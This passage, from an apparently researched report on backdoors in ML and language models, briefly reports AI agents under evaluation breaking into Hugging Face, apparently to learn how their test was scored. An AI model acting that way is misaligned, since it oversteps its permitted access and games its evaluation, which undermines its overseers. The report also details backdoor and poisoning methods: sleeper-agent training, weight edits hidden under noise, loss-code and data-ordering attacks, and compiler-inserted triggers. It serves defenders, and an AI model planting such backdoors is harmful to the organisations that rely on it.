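| Model | One secret position: attacker | One secret position: defender | 16 secret numbers: attacker | 16 secret numbers: defender |
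|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With one secret position, the attacker's and defender's scores also rose together. Qwen2.5 scored 0.58 for the attacker and 0.57 for the defender with 100 triggers, and 0.79 and 0.76 with 1,000. With 16 secret numbers, the attackers' models scored 0.82 to 0.87 on the examples they had trained on but did no better than chance on new ones, because they had memorised many of the examples without finding the rule.

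The failures with 16 secret numbers are weaker evidence than the successes with one position. Sixteen numbers are too few for real cryptographic security, so a specialised algorithm might recover the key where ordinary training fails. As Kaneko acknowledges, the rule is hard at this size for learners that use gradient descent. That explains why this attacker failed, but the experiment doesn't test the claim about every efficient algorithm. That claim rests on the proof, which is short enough to check by hand. The paper is an October 2026 preprint with no published replies so far.

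A second experiment used triggers more like those in earlier attacks. Each trigger was defined by up to ten chosen strings, and an input had to contain all of them to count. Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to reach 5% error, trying sizes from 30 to 10,000 in roughly threefold steps. The typical requirements were the same or one step apart. When they differed, the defender needed more because it trained its model to answer yes or no instead of repeating the attacker's exact procedure.

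Kaneko also tried three published attacks designed to evade detectors. Hidden Killer uses a sentence structure as its trigger, StyleBkd a writing style, and BITE a statistical pattern of words. Averaged over the four models, the attacker and defender scored 0.86 and 0.84 for Hidden Killer, 0.79 and 0.80 for StyleBkd, and 0.90 and 0.88 for BITE. These attacks may still fool a detector, but a defender with enough examples can learn their rules about as well as the attacked model does.

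### Which attacks have cryptographic guarantees

Kaneko sorts earlier work by how information about the trigger rule enters the model. The comparison includes the attacks already described, the language models that Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained with backdoors that survive safety training, and the poisoned preference data of Rando and Tramèr (2024). It also includes *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), which lets the attacker choose the model's whole function.

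| Work | Installation channel | Tester's access | Claimed property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer, StyleBkd, BITE | Poisoned data | Black-box | Evades particular detectors |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Poisoned data | White-box | Persistence |
| Rando and Tramèr | Poisoned preference data | White-box | Persistence |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature backdoor | Direct change to the model | Black-box | Undetectability |
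| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Training randomness | White-box | Undetectability |
| Draguns and colleagues | Weights | White-box | No efficient tester can find a trigger |
| Christiano and colleagues | Direct choice of the function | White-box | No efficient defence, because of obfuscation |
| Kaneko | Labels of poisoned data | White-box | No barrier to reconstruction |

Newer constructions fit the same pattern. Bogdanov and colleagues plant their backdoor through the random numbers, while *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* edit the weights of a trained model. These constructions need access that a stranger who posts text on the web doesn't have, which helps an organisation that trains from scratch and controls its own code, random numbers and weights. But Kaneko's theorem covers only some of what that stranger could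 do.

### A rule can be easy to learn but hard to find

The theorem concerns reconstruction and assumes the defender has labelled triggers to learn from. Suppose the trigger is a random string of 20 letters. A defender with a few examples would recognise it immediately, but one without any would face about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities and could not realistically find it by querying a model that reacted only to the exact string. Kaneko's result does not rule out such a backdoor, so poisoned data could, at least in principle, install a rule that is easy to learn yet undetectable to someone who can only query the model.

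Real models leak more information than this. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned training data, so a tester can sometimes get them to repeat it. The team built a scanner that uses this leaked data and the unusual patterns that triggers cause inside a model. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and recovered working triggers for most of the models that had a backdoor for writing vulnerable code. However, it is designed for fixed triggers.

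A trigger that depends on meaning is harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak its poisoned training data, using a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers, such as "the year is 2028", by working backwards from a known bad behaviour. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

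Kaneko's own experiments include one test without ready-made examples. A search method called Piccolo proposed likely triggers, and the backdoored model's response to each one determined its label. These labels worked as well as true labels when the rule required one or two strings. When it required three to eight, they usually took about three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search used the attacker's exact response as its target, which a real defender might not know.

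The theorem also does not rule out a poisoned rule whose triggers the defender can learn to recognise but not generate, just as someone can check a digital signature without being able to forge one. Ordinary training seems unlikely to learn to verify signatures from examples, but this practical obstacle does not follow from the theorem.

### Poison that works through more than labels

An outsider who writes training documents chooses the whole text, not just its label. Kaneko's definition excludes training inputs that an attacker has optimised against a secret key, because they differ from the inputs on which the backdoor will operate. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the adjusted texts in *Winter Soldier*, which teach a secret response that appears nowhere in the data, and it apparently doesn't cover the backdoor version of *Phantom Transfer* either. Neither paper proves that its attack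 is undetectable, and Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that uses optimised inputs to achieve cryptographic hardness.

Some backdoors have triggers that are not inputs. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one that activates when someone fine-tunes the model, so a rule that sorts inputs into triggers and non-triggers cannot describe it.

It is open to interpretation whether the theorem covers the documents that worked best for Hu and colleagues, which state in plain prose which command belongs with which file path. Kaneko does not discuss such documents, and they are not labelled examples, but Kaneko extends the definition to any dataset that an efficient program could produce from labelled examples. If the rule is that the path contains a certain word, a program could identify the word from a few examples and write the documents itself. On that reading, the theorem covers the attack.

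The theorem would not cover prose that contained the key to a cryptographic rule, because no efficient program could recover that key from examples. But the developer could find the key in the corpus, and the model would have to learn to carry out a cryptographic calculation from a description, which is much harder than recognising a word in a file path. So the theorem probably covers the prose attacks that researchers have tried, but not every attack that prose makes possible.

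### When learning provides a defence

Kaneko's defender needs examples of triggers. Christiano and colleagues study a defender who has none but can examine each input as it arrives, like a bank that checks every loan application before its classifier decides. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function *f*.
2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger, *x\**.
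3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\**, which gives a different answer from *f* on *x\** but disagrees with *f* on at most a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary input or *f\** with the trigger, and must say which.

The defender can win by training a new model on the suspect function's answers to random inputs. Because the two functions rarely disagree, the training data will probably contain no corrupted answers, so the new model should predict the honest answer on the input in question. If several such models disagree with the suspect function's answer, the defender raises the alarm.

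Whether this works depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the proof gives the defender about a 98.5% chance of winning. A neural network with a million weights could have a VC dimension of a million or more, so the same guarantee would require a backdoor that affects no more than about one input in a billion. The general method also takes exponential time, but the defence is efficient if an efficient algorithm can learn the class.

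Defending a model against a backdoor can be easier than learning the model. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If inputs are uniformly random, about one in a billion reaches a given answer 30 questions deep. An attacker who wants a rare trigger must use such a deep branch, so the defender can flag any input that reaches one. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, this would flag at most about one ordinary input in a million.

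For general programs, though, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do much better than guessing, given standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker starts with a keyed function whose answers look random, reverses its answer on the trigger, and obfuscates the program to hide the change. Kaneko argues that a poisoner cannot do this because they never choose the model's function directly.

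That argument removes one obstacle for the defender, but it doesn't make the voting defence work on a poisoned language model. The defence needs an efficient way to learn the model's whole behaviour, and Kaneko shows only that the trigger rule is learnable. Christiano and colleagues also require the attack to work for a random trigger, because hiding a backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger, as a real poisoner does. Neither theorem covers the case where the poisoner picks the trigger and writes whole documents, and the developer has no examples.

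Christiano and colleagues suggest defenders may do better if they know how a model was made. In their obfuscated program, someone with the original key could calculate the honest answer and spot the change. An in-house developer lacks such a key but has the training data. If the model produces a suspicious command, staff can search the corpus for it, and the documents they find may supply the examples that Kaneko's defender needs. The developer should therefore keep an exact copy of everything the model trained on.

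## Base models and teacher models made by others

Suppose the bank also wants a model to flag likely forgeries among scanned payslips. It has only a few thousand scans, too few to train a good image model from scratch, so it downloads a model someone else trained on millions of pictures. The bank's staff adapt it on the bank's own machines, with a seed they agreed with their auditor. These precautions don't constrain the maker of the downloaded model, who could have written any numbers into the weights before publishing them, just as Snoogle could have with the loan classifier.

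The maker of a base model can put a backdoor in directly, whereas a stranger who posts text on the web depends on the developer's model learning the backdoor in training, which may not happen. The maker only has to make sure that the backdoor survives whatever the bank does to the model next.

### Weights that training cannot move

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a persistence theorem, which implies that a backdoor can in principle survive any amount of further training. They showed how to convert any neural network *N* into another, *N′*, that is about three times as large, is one layer deeper, and gives the same answer as *N* on every input. Gradient descent leaves *N′* unchanged, whatever data and measure of error the user trains it with.

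*N′* is the network described earlier, in which three copies of *N* take a majority vote. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the error would change if that weight alone moved slightly. No single weight can change the result of the vote, so the adjustment is always zero.

Any user would soon notice this. A network whose weights never change cannot learn to recognise forged payslips, and the bank would see that the error never falls. The proof also relies on units that jump between 0 and 1, while modern networks use units whose output changes gradually. Nor does the theorem cover the many training recipes that shrink every weight a little at each step, regardless of the error.

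The signature backdoor described earlier could survive the bank's training in a less obvious way. Its verifier rejects every input the bank has, because the bank cannot forge a signature. If the verifier ends in a ReLU, a rejection comes out as zero, and a small change to the verifier's weights leaves it at zero. Gradient descent therefore does not adjust the verifier, while the rest of the network trains normally and the error falls as the bank expects.

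### A faint signal under noise

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes an attack called Sparse Backdoor, which edits an image classifier after training. Such a classifier has an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and one or more fully connected layers, which turn the features into a score for each class. The attack leaves the encoder alone and works on the fully connected layers:

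1. Pick a small random set of features. If the encoder produces 512 features, the set contains 22, which is roughly the square root of 512.
2. Search for a faint pattern that raises those features when added to a picture. This pattern is the trigger. In the experiments, it changed no pixel by more than 24 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.
3. Choose some units in the next layer at random. Add random noise to each one's incoming weights, and also add a random multiple of a secret direction, a list of numbers that is zero everywhere except at the 22 chosen features.
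4. The units that received the largest positive multiples now respond to the trigger. Use them as the secret set for the following layer, and repeat.
5. In the last layer, give the largest multiple to the class that the attacker wants the model to choose.

An ordinary picture should have little effect along the secret direction, so the edits should rarely change its classification.

The noise is there to hide the signal. To tell whether the weights contain noise alone, or noise and a signal, an inspector must solve a problem known as Sparse PCA detection. The inspector receives a number of random lists and must decide whether every entry varies independently and by the same amount, or whether the lists vary a little more along one hidden direction that involves only a few entries. There are about 2 × 10³⁸ ways to choose 22 features out of 512, which is too many to try. When the signal is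 weak enough compared with the noise, no known efficient method does much better than guessing. The belief that no such method exists rests on the assumed difficulty of the planted clique problem, which also supports the 2022 backdoor for networks of ReLUs.

This guarantee is weaker than the one for signatures. The proof shows that an efficient inspector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but not how fast, so an attacker cannot use it to work out how well hidden the backdoor is in a network of a given size.

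The experiments used a small convolutional network (ConvNet), the larger ResNet-18, and a vision transformer (ViT). The datasets were CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (43 kinds of German traffic sign). The last column of the table gives the attack success rate after a defender fine-tuned the fully connected layers for 20 passes over a few hundred clean pictures.

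| Dataset | Model | Accuracy before and after the attack | Attack success | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% → 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% → 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% → 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% → 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% → 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
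| SVHN | ViT | 96.9% → 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% → 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% → 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0% → 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

The paper summarizes the accuracy loss as 1.5 to 8.5 points, but the individual results range from 0.2 to 9.1. Fine-tuning nearly removed the backdoor in two cases and had no noticeable effect in two others, so a user could not rely on fine-tuning to remove it.

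Three published detectors did poorly, with an average score of 0.12. The score is the absolute difference between the share of backdoored models a detector flags and the share of clean models it flags, so 1 is perfect. Because the score can't be negative and each test used only ten pairs of models, even a detector that flagged three models in ten at random would average about 0.16. One detector, UNICORN, reached 0.5 in two of its nine tests, including the ViT on traffic signs, where it flagged five of the ten backdoored models and none of the clean ones. With so few models, this could be luck or a real weakness in the attack.

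The table suggests that measuring accuracy is a much simpler test. Adding the noise without the signal lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points, while the full attack lowered it by between 6 and 9 points in the ConvNet and ResNet-18 models. Anyone who knew the clean model's accuracy could usually pick out the backdoored one. Because this test is efficient, the backdoor is not well hidden in these networks, even if the theorem holds for much wider ones. The ViTs lost at most 1.4 points, which would be far easier to miss.

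An attacker could try to repair the model's accuracy before publishing it. One pass of fine-tuning brought the ConvNet on CIFAR-10 from 74.1% back to 79.1%, and its backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time after 20 passes. For ResNet-18 on house numbers, one pass restored accuracy to 92.9%, but further fine-tuning nearly eliminated the backdoor.

### Which clean model to compare with

The 2022 definition of undetectability compares a backdoored model with the output of an honest training procedure, but the proof for Sparse Backdoor compares it with a clean model that has had random noise added. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* objects that this is a strong assumption, because ordinary training does not produce such weights.

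*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* already answers this objection. Adding a little noise hardly changes a model's answers. In the experiments, the noised and original models agreed on between 97.2% and almost 100% of pictures. The noised model is therefore as harmless as the original, and a sound detector has to pass it. A detector that cannot tell the noised model from the backdoored one must either pass both or wrongly flag the noised one.

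That reasoning applies to a detector that must never reject a harmless model, but the bank is free to reject some. It could refuse any model whose weights contain unexplained noise, and the proof does not show that such noise is hard to notice. The bank would lose very little by doing this, since honest makers rarely have a reason to add noise.

If the attacker has altered a well-known model and published it again, the bank can compare it with the original by subtracting one set of weights from the other. This would reveal the noise but, if the hardness assumption holds, not the signal beneath it. The unexplained difference would be reason enough to use the original. The bank cannot make this comparison if the attacker trained the model and never released a clean version.

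### Using a direction the model already has

In the attack from *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, the secret key is the difference between the features a network has to learn to separate two classes, such as deer and horses. The attack adds no noise. The attacker trains a simple classifier on the network's features for the two classes to find the direction that best separates them, keeps only the largest entries of that direction, and stretches the weights of one late layer along the result. A faint pattern added to a picture of a deer then pushes it across the decision boundary, and the model classifies it as a horse.

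The team tested 16 pairings of network and classes, using photographs and medical images. In the backdoored networks, the triggers worked on 85% to 100% of pictures, but the same triggers also fooled clean networks in 0% to 96% of cases. The backdoor raised the success rate from 0% to 89% in a test on blood cells, but added little in one on tissue samples, where the rate rose from 96% to 100%. Neural Cleanse, a detector that looks for an unusually small trigger, missed all 16 backdoors. When the defender could lose no more than five points of accuracy, trimming, clipping or adding noise to the weights left success rates of at least 35%.

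The paper's claim that the backdoor is undetectable is an unproven conjecture, and it covers only inspectors who have no clean model for comparison and cannot train one. These inspectors could estimate the secret direction, because it comes from the classes and is not random. The hard part is supposed to be telling whether the weights vary more along that direction than training alone would cause. An organisation that trains in-house may be able to train a clean model for comparison. The experiments used standard pretrained networks with only five further passes of training on each dataset, which a small team could repeat.

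### When the user replaces the last layers

Both of these attacks put the backdoor in the layers nearest the output, which the bank would probably discard. The downloaded model sorts pictures into classes such as "deer" and "truck", while the bank needs "genuine" and "forged". The usual way to adapt such a model is to keep the encoder and replace the final layers with newly trained ones, which removes every weight the attacker changed. These backdoors therefore mainly threaten organisations that use a downloaded classifier unchanged or fine-tune it for the same classes.

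BadBone, an attack that researchers demonstrated in the laboratory, targets organisations that adapt a model to a new task. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, the backdoor works only if the user has adapted the model by prompt learning and the input contains the trigger. Prompt learning takes little compute and leaves the downloaded weights unchanged. It learns a small addition to every input, and a table then translates the model's old classes into the new ones.

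Before adaptation, the trigger had no effect. In one test, it succeeded on 0.10% of pictures, the same rate as for a clean model. After adaptation, it succeeded close to 99% of the time on standard image tests, and the model handled ordinary pictures as well as before. The attacker did not need the user's data, because a similar dataset was enough. With a very different dataset, the trigger still worked in one case, but the user would have noticed that the adapted model was nearly useless for its intended task.

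The researchers ran six published defences on the poisoned models. Two detectors, Neural Cleanse and ABS, classified all six models as clean. A third, MNTD, flagged the larger models with high probability but missed most of the smaller ones. One defence suppressed the backdoor but made the model unusable.

These tests examined the models while the backdoor was dormant. A suspicious user could test for triggers after a trial adaptation, and BadBone has no cryptographic guarantee against detection. The attack also depends on the victim choosing prompt learning and following the maker's advice on matching old classes to new ones. The bank could avoid both by training new final layers instead. Help Net Security reports no known use of the attack in deployed systems.

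### Language models with a second model inside

Planting a provably undetectable backdoor is harder in a language model. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues do it in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* by assuming that even an honest maker always scrambles a model before releasing it, perhaps to protect trade secrets. The maker converts the network into a circuit of simple logic gates, applies indistinguishability obfuscation, and converts the result back into a network. This kind of obfuscation guarantees that if two circuits of the same size always give the same answers, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a scrambled circuit came from.

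The attacker adds a check to the circuit before scrambling it. The check uses a pseudorandom generator, a public procedure that stretches a short seed into a longer string that looks random. With a seed of 128 bits and a string of 256, the argument goes like this:

1. The attacker picks a secret seed, runs the generator on it and stores the resulting string in the circuit. The backdoor opens if the input contains a seed that produces the stored string.
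2. Suppose that the circuit contained a truly random string instead. Nobody can efficiently tell the difference, because that is what a secure generator guarantees.
3. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible strings but only 2¹²⁸ seeds, so a random string almost certainly has no seed. The check can then never succeed, and the circuit always answers as the original model would.
4. Obfuscation hides the difference between two circuits that always give the same answers. The circuit with the useless check therefore looks the same as the original model once both are scrambled.

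Together, these steps mean that a scrambled backdoored model cannot be told from a scrambled honest one.

The attacker can hide the seed in the lowest-order bits of an image. Text has no such bits, so Kalavasis and colleagues assume a steganographic function, which conceals a message inside a prompt without changing the prompt's apparent meaning. In their example, a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common typo for 1, so a 128-bit seed would need 128 words that could plausibly be either correct or mistyped. When the prompt contains the right seed, a malicious language model hidden inside the released one generates the output.

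The bank could defend itself by refusing any scrambled model, and would have good reason to anyway, since a network rebuilt from logic gates would probably be very hard to adapt. The language-model version also uses the same seed every time and leaves out the signature check, so someone who decoded one triggered prompt could write others. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* notes that this kind of obfuscation remains impractical.

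The backdoor that Draguns and colleagues compiled into a language model's weights needs no obfuscation. Its triggers are hard to find, but the construction does not hide the backdoor itself, so an inspector might find the compiled circuit among the trained weights. The inspector would not know what triggers the circuit, and might not know what it does, but could reject the model anyway.

### Ten examples and an hour's work

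An attacker who doesn't need a proof can corrupt a model much more cheaply. Digital Trends reports on an experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, who works at the code-security company Semgrep and lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University. She first fine-tuned an open-weight model to switch between JavaScript coding conventions, even when its instructions told it not to. She then taught a model to write code with a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on the machine that uses it. Ten poisoned examples were enough for the model to produce the flaw reliably. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to corrupt than smaller ones.

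The published description mentions no trigger, so the model may have learned to write unsafe code in general. That would be easier to catch than a backdoor, because an ordinary security review of its code could reveal the flaw. The description also gives no success rate to compare with those in the poisoning experiments described earlier. The small number of examples is not very surprising, because a person who fine-tunes a model alone can choose every example, repeat the poisoned ones as often as necessary, and check the result before publishing it. Souly and colleagues needed at least 50 poisoned examples to change GPT-3.5 Turbo's language, but they were adding them to somebody else's training set.

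People who could never train a base model can still carry out this attack. Anyone can download a popular model, alter it and publish the result as an improved or compressed version. An organisation that chooses a base model because it trusts the maker also has to check that its file is the one the maker released.

Semgrep acknowledges in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026) that there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. This is only mildly reassuring, because Semgrep also argues that nobody can reliably detect such tampering. With ordinary software, a determined analyst can work out from the finished program what it will do, but Semgrep points out that no comparable method exists for a model's weights.

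### The site that distributes the file

The bank also has to trust whoever stores the model between the maker's computer and its own. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish models and datasets. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated how the agents behaved and reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored.

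That aim gives no particular reason to suspect the hosted models, but it does not prove that every model and dataset was left unaltered. A user who downloaded a file at the time can check it by comparing its cryptographic hash with that of an earlier copy, or with one the maker published elsewhere. A hash on the same site is weaker evidence, because an intruder who could replace the file might also be able to replace the hash.

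### Models that write training data

An organisation can also depend on a model whose weights it never uses. Developers often train one model, the student, on examples written by another, the teacher. The organisation can read these examples, unlike a model's weights, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that reading them may not be enough to make them safe to train on.

In one experiment, the team instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

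The preference generally carried over only when the teacher and student shared a base model. The main exception was a pair of OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, that apparently began training from the same weights.

A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and a small change δ to the teacher's weights makes its outputs favor owls. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in its weights.

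- The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *J*δ.
- If the student learns to imitate the teacher by reducing the squared difference, one step of gradient descent changes its weights by a small positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*J*δ.
- The inner product of this step with δ is a positive multiple of |*J*δ|², which cannot be negative.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, even if the training inputs have nothing to do with owls. With a different starting point, the student's outputs respond to its weights in a different way, and nothing ties the direction of its step to δ. (The calculation covers one small step, while real fine-tuning takes many, so it explains the effect without predicting its size.)

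By the same calculation, if the hidden change does not affect the teacher's outputs on the training inputs, *J*δ is zero and the student does not pick up the change. For example, a teacher with a signature backdoor answers exactly as a clean model would unless the prompt contains a valid signature, so its answers to the bank's own prompts carry no trace of the backdoor. In this respect, it is safer to learn from a model's answers than to build on its weights. The bank must choose the prompts itself, though, and it should run the teacher on its own machines, because a provider that runs the teacher could change the answers.

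Cloud and colleagues studied general traits, not backdoors. *Phantom Transfer*, described earlier, used a similar method to plant a preference that grew stronger when a prompt mentioned a certain name. Hidden signals can therefore carry at least some conditional behaviour.

The riskiest arrangement is to train a copy of a popular base model on examples written by a stranger's fine-tuned version of the same model. This may seem natural to a small team. Using a teacher from another developer's family of models avoids the shared starting point, but it offers less protection when the teacher writes ordinary prose instead of numbers, because any model trained on the text could pick up a preference expressed through word choice or emphasis.

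### Models that grade answers

Some teams use a second model as a grader. The model in training produces several answers, the grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A dishonest maker could, for example, build a grader that favours code with a particular flaw.

The maker of a grader has less control over the model than someone who writes its training examples. A grader can reward only what the model already produces, so it cannot easily teach a long, specific command that the model would never produce by chance. It can more easily strengthen a bad behaviour that appears occasionally. A true backdoor would also require the trigger to appear in some of the training prompts. In Rando and Tramèr's poisoned preference data, the attackers put it there themselves. The maker of a grader can't do this if the organisation writes its own prompts, but could choose a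 trigger that is likely to occur in them anyway, such as the name of a common programming library.

Graders are also fairly easy to check. The organisation can keep every prompt, answer and score, and have a person or a grader from another maker rescore a sample. If the two graders disagree mainly about answers that mention one library, someone should read those answers before training continues.

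## Training software and hardware

After the bank has chosen its data, agreed on a seed with its auditor and carefully picked a base model, it still has to run a training program. Its staff may write a page or two of the code, but that code calls large libraries written by outside programmers. A compiler then translates the program for chips that nobody at the bank can inspect.

### A library with the powers of a trainer

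In the earlier formal definition, a dishonest trainer runs the procedure *Backdoor* instead of *Train*. A corrupt library can do the same on the bank's own computer. The library receives the examples, draws the random numbers, calculates every change to the weights and writes the finished file, so it can produce any model that Snoogle could have produced.

The library's author may never see the model, but this hardly limits the attack. For the signature backdoor, the library needs only to contain the public verification key, and the author keeps the signing key.

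*Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020), a survey, notes that many industries train models on their own premises with private data, and that compromised code can still reach them. An employee who can change the training code has the same power as the author of a library that the code uses.

### A second task hidden in the loss

Training needs a measure of how wrong the model currently is, called the loss, and each step changes the weights to reduce it. The attacker in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* alters only the code that calculates this number. On each batch of examples it attacks, the altered code takes four steps:

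1. Calculate the ordinary loss.
2. Copy the examples, add the trigger to each copy and label it with the answer the attacker wants.
3. Calculate the loss on the copies.
4. Return a weighted sum of the two losses.

The rest of the program is honest. It trains the model to reduce the number it receives, and so teaches it both tasks.

This attacker never sees a result, so they can't try several weightings and keep the best, as an outside trainer could. The code instead chooses the weighting during training. It calculates the gradient of each loss, the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and picks the weighting that makes the combined gradient as short as possible. Suppose the two gradients are at right angles and the backdoor's is twice as long. The shortest combination gives the ordinary loss a weight of 0.8 and the backdoor loss 0.2. A small step against the combined gradient then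 reduces both losses by the same amount, so neither task is learned at the other's expense.

The table shows four of the experiments. The last column gives the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, before and after the attack.

| Task | Trigger | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on the attacker's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
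| Recognising objects, fine-tuned | One pixel | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Counting faces in a photo | One pixel | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judging film reviews | A director's name | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

In the face-counting model, the trigger switched the task from counting faces to identifying four chosen people. The film-review model classified a review as positive whenever it named the director Ed Wood, so the attacker didn't have to tamper with the input. A compromised library could similarly make the bank's classifier approve everyone who works for a certain employer.

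An inspector who examined the training data would find nothing, because the doctored copies exist only in memory. Examining the finished model might not help either, because the attacker can add a third term to the loss that trains the model to pass a particular detector. Evading the detector Neural Cleanse this way lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. But that result covers one known test, and nobody has proved that every efficient test would fail.

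Reading the code would reveal the attack, including the trigger, but automated tests probably would not. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in three popular PyTorch libraries checked only the shape of the loss, not whether its value was correct. The extra calculations also slow training and use more memory, which could expose the attack, but the attacker can confine them to a tenth of the batches, and few teams know exactly how long a run should take.

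The paper proposes a stricter check based on the graph PyTorch keeps of the operations that lead to each loss. An expert can approve and sign the correct graph in advance, and the program then compares PyTorch's graph with the signed one at every step. This catches the extra operations if the attacker controls only the loss code, but an attacker who controls the whole library can disable the comparison.

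### Clean data in a chosen order

In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor by changing only which examples the model received at each step, without altering any example or label. This is one of the attacks on training randomness mentioned earlier.

The order of training examples matters because each step starts from where the last one ended. For example, suppose a model has one weight, starting at 0, and two training examples that pull it towards 1 and −1, with each step covering a tenth of the remaining distance. If the pull towards 1 comes first, the weight moves to 0.1 and then to −0.01. In the opposite order, it ends at 0.01. The later example has slightly more influence, and an attacker can exploit such differences over thousands of steps.

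To plant a backdoor, the attacker calculates how a batch of doctored pictures would change the model's weights, then draws 300 random batches of clean pictures and gives the model the one whose effect is most similar. The model learns roughly what it would have learned from the doctored pictures, without receiving them.

On CIFAR-10, a trigger resembling a flag made the model assign 91% of pictures to the attacker's chosen class, compared with over 99% for a model trained on doctored pictures and about 10% for a clean model. The rate varied widely with the target class, with a standard deviation of 13 points. An attacker who could not read the model and had to train a stand-in alongside it reached between 49% and 68%, depending on the batch size. A second trigger, made of nine white lines, reached at most 34% with access to the model and 18% without. Both triggers altered about 30% of the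 picture, enough for a person to notice.

Breaking a model this way is much easier than controlling it. When the attacker sorted the examples by how badly the model did on them, accuracy on CIFAR-10 never rose above about 31%, compared with 90.5% without the attack. Disrupting a single pass through the data could set training back for more than 90 further passes.

Inspecting the dataset would not reveal the backdoor attack, because all the data is genuine. The attack repeats some examples and leaves others out, so a record of the order in which the program used them would be more useful. An auditor who has the random seed can regenerate the correct order and compare it with the record. But Shumailov and colleagues list the operating system, the disk and the storage manager among the places where an attacker could interfere, and all of these act after the program has chosen its examples. The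 program should therefore record a hash of each batch just before using it. The auditor can check these hashes without repeating the training.

### Compilers that add a backdoor

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a backdoor into a program whose source code is clean. ImpNet, by Clifford and colleagues, does the same to neural networks. It modifies TVM, a widely used compiler for machine-learning models, so that the compiler adds a small detector beside the network. If the detector finds the attacker's trigger in the input, the compiled model returns the attacker's output instead of the network's.

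The image trigger is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels with three colour values each. Every value either equals the patch's average or differs from it by one step, in a secret pattern of 300 bits. A person cannot see the pattern, and a tester trying random patterns would never find it. The text trigger is the spacing between occurrences of the word "and". Seven gaps of up to nine words each give 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, possibilities. The chosen spacing appears nowhere in Wikipedia, but a tester who knew the style of trigger could try every possibility on a small classifier in a day or so.

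The backdoor worked every time and had no effect on ordinary inputs. Neither the source code nor the weights contained it. Clifford and colleagues then searched a compiled language model with Ghidra, a tool for analysing compiled programs. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000. Three helper functions also had revealing names, but an attacker who distributes the compiled model could rename them. The team considers detection possible for someone who knows the exact attack but impractical in general.

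That is a judgement about difficulty, not a cryptographic guarantee. ImpNet stores its secret pattern in the program, so an analyst who found the detector could use the backdoor. A compiler that inserted a signature verifier would remove this weakness, and the 2022 proof of black-box undetectability would then apply.

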